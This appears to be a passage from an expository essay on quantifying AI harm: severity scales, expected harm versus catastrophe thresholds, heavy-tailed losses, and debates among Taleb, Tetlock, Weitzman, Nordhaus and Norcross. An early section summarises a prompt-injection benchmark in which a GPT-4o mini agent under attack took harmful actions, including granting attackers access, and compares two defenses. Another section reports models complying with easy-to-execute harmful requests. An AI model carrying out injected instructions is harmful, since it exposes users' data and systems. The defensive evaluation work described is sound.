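A program assigns the grade from a log of the agent's actions. It first checks whether an action expanded privileges, then whether it reached anyone else, and then whether anyone could reverse it. The scale grades the kind of action, not how much damage it did. Giving an attacker access to a lunch menu is L5, the same grade as giving access to medical records, while permanently deleting a user's only copy of a year's work is L3. To estimate expected harm from these grades, one would also need to know what was in the files.

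Owiredu-Ashley tested four models in 410 episodes. With no defense, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions. All the harm came from GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, so the two comparisons below cover only that model.

The first defense, which removed some of the agent's tools, cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%. But in one of about 55 episodes, the agent still took an L4 action, which the benchmark's own success check missed. This case proves that the defense was imperfect, but one case is too few to estimate how often it fails, because the true rate could plausibly be anything from well under 1% to about 10%.

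The second defense marked untrusted text so that the model could recognize it. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 50 episodes (40%) with the defense, compared with 24 of 50 (48%) without it, but the number of L5 and L6 episodes rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the episodes the defense failed to stop became more dangerous. With so few episodes, however, both changes could easily be due to chance. If the defense had no effect and the four L5 and L6 episodes were divided at random between the two groups, the defended group would have at least three of them about 31% of the time.

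Even if the counts were exact, the choice of weights would determine whether the defense counted as helpful. The table covers only episodes at L4 and above.

| | L4 | L5 | L6 | Total using level numbers | Total if each level counts ten times the one below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 30 | 0 | 1 | 126 | 1,300 |
| With defense | 24 | 1 | 2 | 113 | 2,340 |

The last column weights L4 at 10, L5 at 100 and L6 at 1,000. The defense reduces the total by 10% when the level numbers themselves are the weights, but increases it by 80% with the last column's tenfold weights. Most of that increase comes from one additional L6 episode.

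Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also graded 188 of the episodes from plain descriptions of the agent's actions. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. Each model gave the same grade as the program in 86% to 97% of episodes, and the models' errors were more often too high than too low.

However, all three judges graded every L6 episode as L4. These episodes were so rare that the mistakes barely affected the agreement score. But if each level is weighted ten times as heavily as the one below, each mistake gives one of the worst episodes a hundredth of its proper weight. A judge that sorts episodes reliably can therefore still be unreliable for estimating expected harm, which depends most on the grades that are hardest to check.

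### Severity times the chance of follow-through

An agent's actions have direct effects, but a harmful answer from a chatbot causes damage only if someone acts on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, include that step by multiplying two quantities:

expected harm = severity × P(someone carries out the harm, given the model's response).

Chen and colleagues use a language model to rate the severity of each harmful request from 1 to 5. The same model rates how hard the harm would be to carry out, based on the expertise, equipment and time needed and any legal obstacles. People then checked the difficulty ratings. Chen and colleagues assume that a harm is less likely the harder it is to carry out.

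Expected harm is calculated here by multiplying likelihood by a severity level from 1 to 5, so it isn't measured in deaths or dollars. The worst harm counts only five times as much as the mildest, so differences in likelihood will often decide which expected harm is higher. Suppose one request has severity 5 and cost 5, another has severity 3 and cost 1, and each additional level of cost makes the harm ten times less likely. The second harm is then 10,000 times more likely, and its expected harm is 6,000 times higher. But if each level of severity were 100 times worse than the one below, the first harm would be 10,000 times more severe, and the two expected harms would be equal.

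Chen and colleagues used their ratings to check whether models refuse the right requests. At a given severity, harms that are easier to carry out are more likely to happen, so a well-calibrated model should refuse those requests most reliably. They found the opposite. Among requests of severity 3, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complied with 34% of those rated easiest to carry out, 7% of those one level harder and about 1% or less of the rest.

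The pattern matters because people seem to ask mostly for harms that are easy to carry out. Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average cost scores of 1.35 and 1.13, and the average in four standard test sets was about 1.5 times as high. A developer who relied on those test sets would measure refusals on a mix of harms that is harder to carry out than what people usually request.

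Models should not necessarily shift their caution toward easy harms, for two reasons. First, a single severity level can cover harms of very different sizes, and the requests that are hard to carry out may be the most harmful in their level. If so, the refusals are better calibrated than they look. Second, easy harms are the ones people can most often cause without AI. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that attackers would have caused anyway, but Chen and colleagues' formula does not, so it can give a high score to an answer that made no difference.

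### Estimating losses in dollars

Some risk models estimate losses directly instead of using level numbers. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for AI, scenario-based risk estimation and Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds. A scenario-based model traces a path from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely the path is and how much harm would result. Cybersecurity analysts have long used a similar method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). FAIR works with the same quantities as Anterola and colleagues' method (attempts, success rate and loss per success), but with a range of possible values for each. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of losses.

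Here is an invented example. Attackers using an AI system make 20 attempts a year, and 10% succeed. Of the successes, 90% cost $1 million, 9% cost $100 million and 1% cost $10 billion. The average loss per success is

0.9 × $1 million + 0.09 × $100 million + 0.01 × $10 billion = about $110 million,

and with two successes a year, the expected loss is about $220 million. The same model also gives the binary measure. Losses above $1 billion happen 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. Those rare losses account for 91% of the expected loss, so the estimate is only as good as the 1% figure.

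Jackson and colleagues point out that some FAIR-style models treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated, which can bias the result. Suppose the number of attempts a year is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and the success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. If the two are independent, the average is two successes a year. If a more capable AI system raises both together, the average is 2.5, because attempts are more likely to succeed in the years when there are more of them.

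A Bayesian network represents such connections explicitly. It is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model can find serious software flaws without help. If it can, the probability of a loss above $1 billion within a year is 10%, and if it can't, the probability is 0.5%. The overall probability is

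0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 3.35%.

Now suppose the model passes a test that 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable models pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises from 30% to 79%, and the probability of a billion-dollar loss rises to about 8%. Analysts can add new test results to the network this way without redoing the whole estimate.

The network in this example ends in a yes-or-no event, as a threshold requires, so it needs no severity weights. Replacing that event with a range of losses would let it produce expected harm too. The harder problem with either approach is finding the numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates of a network's probabilities, and that large networks take a lot of computation. They add that rapidly improving AI systems undermine the assumption in existing cybersecurity models that attackers are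 human and use fairly stable methods.

Both approaches also work best for harms that already have a natural unit. Losses from theft can be added up in dollars, but an estimate that includes lost privacy or a rigged election still needs a way to compare these different harms.

### What 272 experts rated

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the most ambitious attempt to rate very different AI harms on one scale. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about, and the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

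For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, four of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
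| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most slight irregularities |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
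| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide loss of privacy | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

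MIT FutureTech explains that when several kinds of harm were possible, the experts were to use the highest level that applied. Different kinds of harm are therefore not added together. An event with 90 deaths, a $90 million loss and a leak of data on 900,000 people gets level 3, the same level as an event whose only effect is a $2 million loss.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average level in the scenario without new safeguards. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average probability of catastrophe. The last column is recalculated with each level counting 100 times as much as the one below, which matches the width of the middle dollar bands. On this scale, a certain catastrophe scores 100.

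| Risk | Average level | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm with hundredfold weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 21.6 to 22.0 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 16.8 to 17.2 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 21.1 to 21.6 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 18.1 to 18.6 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 13.0 to 13.4 |

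The recalculation needs only two figures for each risk: the points given to level 5 and the average level. For dangerous capabilities, 21.5 of the 100 points went to level 5. The overall average was 3.49, so the other 78.5 points must average about 3.08, and between 6 and 54 of them must have gone to level 4. A point at level 4 counts 1/100 as much as a point at level 5, so level 4 adds between 0.06 and 0.54 to the 21.5, and the lower levels add almost nothing.

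False information averages 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49 on a scale that spans four points, so by average level they are almost equally serious. If each level counts a hundred times as much as the one below, dangerous capabilities are 1.6 to 1.7 times as serious as false information, and competitive dynamics and power centralization swap ranks. With tenfold weights, dangerous capabilities would still rank above false information, but the order of competitive dynamics and power centralization would depend on how the experts divided their remaining points.

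With hundredfold weights, expected harm is also nearly the same number as the probability of catastrophe. The steeper the weights, the closer the severity-weighted measure comes to a binary measure with its line at the top level, because every catastrophe gets the same weight, even though the top level covers everything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction.

An average level can also understate the amount of harm. A rating of 3.49 falls between substantial and severe. But if the catastrophes were financial, a 21.5% chance of losing at least $100 billion would alone be an expected loss of at least $21.5 billion, more than twice the top of the severe band.

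The average also hides much of what safeguards would do. In the scenario with pragmatic safeguards, the average level fell by a similar, modest amount for every risk (0.36 to 0.53), while the probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. Environmental harm is not among the top five risks by average level, but with safeguards its probability of catastrophe was the same as that of dangerous capabilities, at 12%. Readers can rank the risks by either measure on MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website for the survey results.

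These rankings are imprecise. The confidence intervals for competitive dynamics and power centralization overlap almost completely, and partly different groups of experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues also report that the experts disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level, which steep weights count most heavily. That disagreement is a reason to distrust small differences in the last column, but not to prefer the average level, which seems stable because it treats a catastrophe as only one step worse than a severe harm.

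When asked separately to name the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralization and 22.1% chose disinformation. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by average level on the scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may care about something the scale doesn't capture, although the experts could also choose risks outside their expertise on this question.

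### Who sets the weights?

Each level of a severity scale sets exchange rates between different kinds of harm, as the catastrophe lines in laws and company policies do. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, severe harm begins at about 100 deaths, a $100 million loss or a leak of data on more than 1 million people. At that level, one death counts the same as a $1 million loss or a leak of data on 10,000 people. The dollar value per death is ten times the one at their catastrophe line.

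Anyone who averages severity levels across different kinds of harm relies on comparisons that can be hard to defend. A leak of identifiable data on 2 million people is rated "severe", while an accident that kills 50 people is rated only "substantial". Election interference with widespread misinformation is rated "minor", the same level as a loss of $10,000 to $1 million.

Saeri and colleagues describe the scale as a compromise. They adapted it from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and from scales by Simon Mylius, one of the paper's coauthors. Six experts then tried it out. The researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The designers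 have a lot of influence over what counts as a catastrophe, since some catastrophes would already have been happening under the original threshold.

Leaving a harm off the scale effectively gives it a weight of zero. None of the ten kinds of harm covers animals or AI systems. Saeri and colleagues did ask experts about the welfare of AI systems and told them to adapt the column on human and civil rights, but the experts found this difficult. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgment that the issue is unimportant.

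The scale also needs a baseline against which to measure harm. One expert on the panel gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so that fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover, the harm from the formula could be counted as all of those deaths or only the difference in deaths between the formula and the test. The severity levels don't specify which baseline to use, so two experts who agree on the facts but choose different baselines could differ by a whole level.

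The people who choose the weights are seldom those most exposed to the harm. A developer that sets its own weights, for example, is deciding how much other people's losses count. Chen and colleagues left the severity ratings to a language model, and Owiredu-Ashley alone decided the order of privilege, reach and reversibility. Vei and colleagues argue that affected users and communities should help judge severity, because companies' internal assessments tend to focus on compliance. Saeri and colleagues' panel gives this argument some support, since it rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable groups, and general-purpose AI developers and governments as the most responsible for reducing the risks.

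The people affected by a harm can help judge how bad it is, but they may know little about how likely it is. An assessor can therefore ask technical experts for the probability of each kind of harm at each severity level, and ask a broader group for the weights. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale, which could supply these weights. If the group can't agree, the assessor can calculate the ranking under each proposed set of weights. Dangerous capabilities rank above false information whether the assessor uses level numbers, tenfold weights or hundredfold weights, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree on that comparison. To compare competitive dynamics with power centralization, they would first have to agree on how much worse a catastrophe is than a severe harm.

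## Can expected harm be estimated when the worst outcomes dominate it?

The ranking of Model A and Model B by expected harm depends on how much a catastrophe costs. So far that figure has been $10 billion for both models. In the table, only that figure changes.

| Cost of one catastrophe | Model A, expected harm | Model B, expected harm | Which is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $1.10 billion | $0.13 billion | A, by a factor of 8.5 |
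| $108 billion | $1.11 billion | $1.11 billion | About equal |
| $1 trillion | $1.20 billion | $10.03 billion | B, by a factor of 8.4 |
| $100 trillion | $11.1 billion | $1,000 billion | B, by a factor of 90 |

The ranking flips at about $108 billion, where Model B's extra catastrophes cost as much as Model A's extra small harms. The binary measure doesn't change, because every catastrophe in the table is above the $1 billion line. An analyst using expected harm therefore has to know how bad the worst outcomes would be, and evidence about those is usually the scarcest.

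### When the average is infinite

Real catastrophes would come in many sizes. Suppose they follow a power law with tail index a, and let m be the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe. Among catastrophes, the probability of a loss of at least s is then (m/s)ᵃ. The average loss is the area under this curve, which is m for the flat stretch from 0 to m and m/(a − 1) for the rest:

average loss = m + m/(a − 1) = m × a/(a − 1).

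If the smallest catastrophe costs $1 billion, the average is $6 billion with an index of 1.2 and $11 billion with an index of 1.1. With an index of 1 or less, the average is infinite.

We can see why by dividing the losses into bands that each cover a factor of ten. Each band is ten times wider than the one before, but the curve is 10ᵃ times lower. With an index of 1 these effects cancel, so every band adds the same area and the total never stops growing. With an index of 1.1, each band adds 79% as much as the one before, so the total is finite, but it takes many bands to get close to it.

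If losses follow a power law with index a and smallest loss m, the share of expected harm from losses above s is (m/s)ᵃ⁻¹. With an index of 1.1, half of expected harm comes from losses more than 1,024 times the smallest, which make up only one catastrophe in 2,048. A tenth comes from losses more than 10 billion times the smallest. If the smallest is $1 billion, those losses would exceed $10 quintillion, roughly 100,000 times the world's yearly output. So even a finite average can depend on losses too large to ever happen.

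### What a sample misses

Suppose someone had records of 1,000 catastrophes whose losses follow a power law with an index of 1.1. The true average is 11 times the smallest possible loss, but the average of the records would typically be only about 6 times that minimum. More than half of the expected harm comes from losses larger than the largest one recorded, which would typically be about 500 times the minimum. Even with a million records, the average would typically be only a little over 8 times the minimum.

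In about 91% of large samples, the sample average is below the true average, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that percentage. The other 9% include samples that contain an enormous loss, and their averages are so far above the true one that the errors balance out across all samples. More data does shrink the typical error, but halving it takes about 2,048 times as many catastrophes, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

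An analyst could instead estimate the tail index and put it into the formula. The standard error of the usual estimate is about a/√n for n catastrophes. With 480 catastrophes and a true index of 1.1, the 95% range would run from about 1.0 to 1.2, so the average loss could be anything from 6 times the smallest loss to infinity. AI developers have far fewer than 480 catastrophes to study, and Perrier notes that there is little empirical data on AI risk in general.

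Importance sampling, which draws rare outputs more often and uses weights to correct for this, can produce more cases to study. The ideal sampler depends on the measure. For the probability of crossing a catastrophe line, it would draw only catastrophes, in proportion to their probability, while for expected harm it would draw each outcome in proportion to its probability times its severity.

For Model B with $10 billion catastrophes, that means the draws are 77% catastrophes, 15% serious harms and 8% minor ones. A catastrophe has a natural probability of 10⁻¹¹ per output, so its weight is 10⁻¹¹/0.77, and multiplying by $10 billion gives $0.13. A minor harm has a natural probability of 10⁻⁵, so its weight is 10⁻⁵/0.077, and multiplying by $1,000 also gives $0.13. Every draw gives $0.13, the expected harm per output, so there is no sampling error.

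Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the answer, but it indicates where to look. With an index of 1.1, half of the catastrophes it drew would be more than 1,024 times as severe as the smallest. The ideal sampler for the binary measure would draw one that severe once in 2,048 draws. A less safe model, like the one Angell and colleagues sampled from, gives harmful answers more often, but there is no particular reason to expect it to favor the most severe ones.

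### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts

The binary measure needs no average, but the former options trader Taleb (2020) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that these problems are not a reason to prefer it. Taleb agrees that yes-or-no forecasts are much easier to get right, but thinks few people need them, because people face open-ended losses. A good forecast of whether a loss will pass some line gives little information about how large it will be.

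The mistake Taleb has in mind is to multiply the probability of crossing a line by the loss at the line and treat the result as the expected loss. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the correct figure for a line at K as

K × P(S ≥ K) + ∫ P(S ≥ s) ds, with s running from K to infinity.

The shortcut leaves out the second term, which expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) includes. This omission matters little when the tail is thin. If outcomes follow a bell curve and one in 1,000 crosses the line, the correct figure is about 9% higher than the shortcut. If they follow a power law with index a, it is a/(a − 1) times as high as the shortcut, or 11 times when a is 1.1.

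Taleb argues that heavy-tailed variables have no typical "disaster". Insurance against one would be like a health policy that paid a fixed sum to anyone who was "very ill", whatever the illness. He gives the example of Morgan Stanley, which correctly predicted a fall in the US housing market in 2007. The bank lost about $10 billion because its hedge paid off in a mild decline but lost money in a severe one. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb makes a similar point about the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but practically nobody foresaw 20 million deaths.

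The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the average loss and the catastrophe line are both $1 billion, and that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When σ is 1, Taleb's formulas for this case give a 31% chance of crossing the line, and losses above it contribute $0.69 billion to expected harm. When σ is 3, the chance falls to 7% but the contribution rises to $0.93 billion. If σ rose from 1 to 3, a developer who reported only the chance of crossing the line would appear to have made the system much safer.

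### Are yes-or-no forecasts robust?

Taleb claims that binary forecasts are "not particularly prone to model error". The abstract of *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) similarly calls them "largely immune" to it. This is because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so no single outcome can ruin a forecaster's record, whereas one huge loss can outweigh everything before it.

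This claim is too strong for rare catastrophes. The table compares two tail indices that would be hard to tell apart with a few hundred observations.

| | Index 1.05 | Index 1.2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of 10 times the smallest loss | 8.9% | 6.3% | 1.4 |
| Probability of 1,000 times the smallest loss | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 4,000 | 2.8 |
| Probability of a million times the smallest loss | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 16 million | 7.9 |
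| Average loss, as a multiple of the smallest | 21 | 6 | 3.5 |

Far enough into the tail, the choice of index changes the exceedance probability by a larger factor than it changes the average. Taleb is right that the absolute error is tiny, since both probabilities in the third row are below one in a million. But the relative error matters to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because they need to know whether it is eight times more likely than the estimate.

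Taleb's case is stronger if the index might be as low as 1, because the average would then be infinite, while the probability in the third row would only be double its value at 1.05. The binary measure is robust when the line is close to outcomes that people have observed many times. When the line is further out, the measure depends on the same guess about the tail as expected harm does.

Taleb and colleagues also start from a probability and work out the size of the loss that goes with it. If a forecaster says one in 1,000 and the truth is one in 2,000, the loss at the true probability is 1.9 times the loss at the forecast probability when the tail index is 1.1, and 4 times when it is 0.5. They show that when the probability is uncertain, the expected size of the loss can be infinite even if the error in the probability is small.

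The infinity comes from the possibility that the true probability is almost zero, so it depends on how much data there is. By their formula, an analyst who starts by treating every probability as equally likely and then sees no catastrophes gets an infinite expected size whenever the index is 1 or less. Seeing ten catastrophes would make the expected size finite for any index above about 0.09. Tests of AI systems are usually closer to the case with no catastrophes. Taleb and colleagues put the index well below 1 for pandemics and for wars, and conclude that forecasting tournaments are useless for both.

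### Tetlock's reply and nested questions

They mean the tournaments of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied how well people forecast world events for the US intelligence community. The best performers, known as superforecasters, beat the competing teams by wide margins. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure the tails of distributions. The organizers chose questions that would resolve soon, such as how many casualties a naval clash would cause, so that forecasters could quickly learn whether they were right. They also kept to events with an estimated chance of 10% to 90%, to avoid questions so hard that nobody could improve or so easy that everyone would get them right.

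Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution requires probabilities. If every worst-case story justified action, anyone who could tell one could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Deciding which stories to ignore requires at least a rough judgment of how likely they are. As an example of a useful forecast, they ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any real decision. Both could be right, since a tenfold change in a probability matters much more than a change of two percentage points.

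The disagreement is partly about what to do instead of forecasting. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that Taleb and Tetlock never finished their 2013 paper, in part because Tetlock did not accept "anti-fragility", or making institutions robust to extreme shocks, as an alternative to estimating probabilities. Making institutions robust is expensive, so somebody has to choose which shocks to prepare for first.

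Tetlock and colleagues concede that estimating the chance of a war with millions of deaths would require forecasts of the whole distribution. They also expect training to help forecasters less as events become rarer, though nobody knows how rare events must be before it stops helping.

To get such forecasts, Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters for the death tolls that they think have a 50%, 25%, 1% and 0.1% chance of occurring, rather than for the probability of crossing one line. Each answer is a point on the exceedance curve. Nested yes-or-no questions (more than 1 million deaths? more than 10 million?) would trace the same curve by fixing the death tolls and asking for the probabilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with separate questions about two levels, catastrophe and extinction, as Karger describes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters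 and experts think about existential risks*.

Taleb's answer to nesting, in a footnote to the 2020 paper, is that copying an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. An estimate doesn't have to be exact, though, so the question is how much expected harm a finite series would miss. Suppose that catastrophes start at $1 billion with an index of 1.1, and forecasters correctly answer six questions, with lines at $1 billion, $10 billion and so on to $100 trillion. Losses above $100 trillion still account for 32% of expected harm, and the answers put no upper limit on that harm.

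If losses can't exceed $100 trillion, the same six answers imply that the average catastrophe costs between $3.4 billion and $31 billion. With 17 questions, and each line set at twice the previous one, the upper bound on that average is about twice the lower bound. Nested questions can therefore give a usable estimate of expected harm, but only if severity has a ceiling.

Tournaments often score forecasts by the Brier rule, which hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. In one version, scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores 2.000, and one who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance scores 1.996. Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic rule, which would give scores of −13.8 and −6.9. But no scoring rule can correct forecasts of events that don't happen during the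 scoring period. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not bring the two groups materially closer.

### Putting a ceiling on severity

Some harms have a natural ceiling. An AI system can't kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive, and one year's economic loss probably can't exceed the world's yearly output. A ceiling makes the average harm finite, whatever the tail index. Taleb still treats variables such as the number of victims as unbounded, because the ceiling is so high.

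The table shows the average cost of a catastrophe in billions of dollars. A catastrophe is any loss of at least $1 billion, and any loss above the ceiling counts as equal to the ceiling.

| Tail index | Ceiling of $100 trillion | Ceiling of $1,000 trillion | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 14.8 | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 46 | 75 | Infinite |
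| 0.5 | 631 | 1,999 | Infinite |

A tenfold error in the ceiling changes the average by less than 10% when the index is 1.1 or more, but by a factor of more than three when the index is 0.5.

In that last row, only 0.3% of catastrophes reach the $100 trillion ceiling, but they account for half of the expected harm. Expected harm is therefore roughly twice the probability of reaching the ceiling times $100 trillion, so it behaves almost like a binary measure, as it does with steep severity weights. Similarly, as the cost of a catastrophe rises, the ratio between the expected harms of Models A and B approaches 100, their ratio on the binary measure.

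Choosing a ceiling also involves a value judgment. One year of world output is about $100 trillion, but a collapse lasting decades would cost many times that. At $10 million per death, the rate implied by most levels of Wisakanto and colleagues' severity scale, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as $80,000 trillion, or 800 times a year's output. Raising the ceiling from $100 trillion to $80,000 trillion increases the average by 20% if the index is 1.1 and 28-fold if it is 0.5. Someone who thinks extinction is also bad because it prevents future people from being born would want an even higher ceiling.

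### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ceilings don't solve the underlying problem. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is about how much people today should give up to be sure of having a little more in the future. It starts from the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich. In Weitzman's main example, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.

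Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve. If economists knew the curve's width, disasters would be rare enough for the calculation to give a finite answer. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives a distribution with power-law tails, because some of those widths make disasters much more likely.

The value of an extra dollar then rises exponentially as growth becomes more negative, while the probability of such growth falls only as a power law. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them.

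To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption can't fall. The floor depends on a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life (based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death) but applies to civilization as a whole. If this parameter is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra dollar at the floor is worth about 10,000 times its value today. If the parameter is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1% and the multiple is about a million. The theorem is that the answer grows without limit as the parameter increases, however much data there is. Weitzman therefore warns that setting any ceiling or floor leaves a large number that depends on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand".

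Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs two strong assumptions together: the tail must be fat enough, and harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He finds the second unrealistic. If society could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, the assumption implies that it should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

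Nordhaus tested the first assumption against two databases of historical collapses in consumption and found that the tails did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply. This offers some reassurance about the kinds of economic disaster that have already happened, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, which could cause kinds of disaster that neither database includes.

Nordhaus also distinguishes between tails that matter and tails that make a decision impossible. Planners deciding how far from a fault line to allow building could prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance levels off for rarer earthquakes, the tail matters but the planners can still find a best policy. If it keeps growing, from 100 meters to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy. Developers could run the same check on an AI risk estimate by raising the ceiling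 tenfold several times and seeing whether their decision changes.

The severity of the worst outcomes often doesn't affect a decision, because a decision depends on the difference in harm between two options, not on the total harm under each. Nordhaus gives the case of an asteroid that no policy could stop. The collision would be equally terrible under every policy, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Likewise, if two safeguards for an AI system leave the chance of extinction unchanged, a developer can choose between them without deciding how bad extinction would be.

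The ceiling matters again when only one option affects the worst outcomes. Suppose one safeguard prevents $50 million of fraud a year, while another reduces the yearly chance of a worst-case loss by one in a million. If the ceiling is $10 trillion, the second safeguard is worth $10 million a year, so the developer should choose the first. If the ceiling is $100 trillion, the second is worth $100 million a year and is the better choice.

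## How does each measure weigh many small harms against one disaster?

The binary measure gives no weight to harms below the catastrophe line, however many there are. If the invented Model A caused a trillion minor harms a year instead of a million, its score would stay the same. Expected harm counts every loss in proportion to its size, so ten million losses of $1,000 count as much as one $10 billion catastrophe. Under this measure, enough small harms can outweigh any disaster of finite size.

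Many people find both commitments hard to accept. Moral philosophers have debated them for decades, usually with examples that involve headaches and deaths rather than dollars.

### The case for adding harms up

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough mild headaches are worse than one person's death. Norcross is addressing consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, and the argument works as a chain:

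1. Enough mild headaches are worse than one mildly sprained ankle.
2. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle.
3. The chain continues up to some harm just short of death, perhaps a mutilation, and enough of those are worse than one death.
4. "Worse than" is transitive: if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.
5. So enough mild headaches are worse than one death.

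One way to resist the argument is to deny one of its steps, for example by holding that death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross replies that one person's death would then be worse than every sentient being in the universe suffering severe mutilation. Denying a step between milder harms seems even less plausible.

Another objection is that the chain might never reach death. Even if enough instances of each harm can outweigh some slightly worse harm, the harms could worsen by smaller and smaller amounts, as 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 approach 1 without reaching it. Norcross's argument needs a finite chain from the mild harm to death.

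One can also accept every link and reject transitivity. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option is better. Anyone who ranks AI systems by a single number cannot reject transitivity, because the order of numbers is transitive.

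Norcross adds that most people accept such trades in practice. A US speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives a year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross denies that it matters that nobody can identify the victims of higher speed limits. If a governor used a hydrogen bomb to kill the last survivors of an accident, so that nobody could ever learn who they were, the governor would still have killed them.

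Cost-benefit analysis compares small and large harms by valuing both in money. According to *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a statistical life at about $8 million. At that rate, 8,000 losses of $1,000 count as much as one death.

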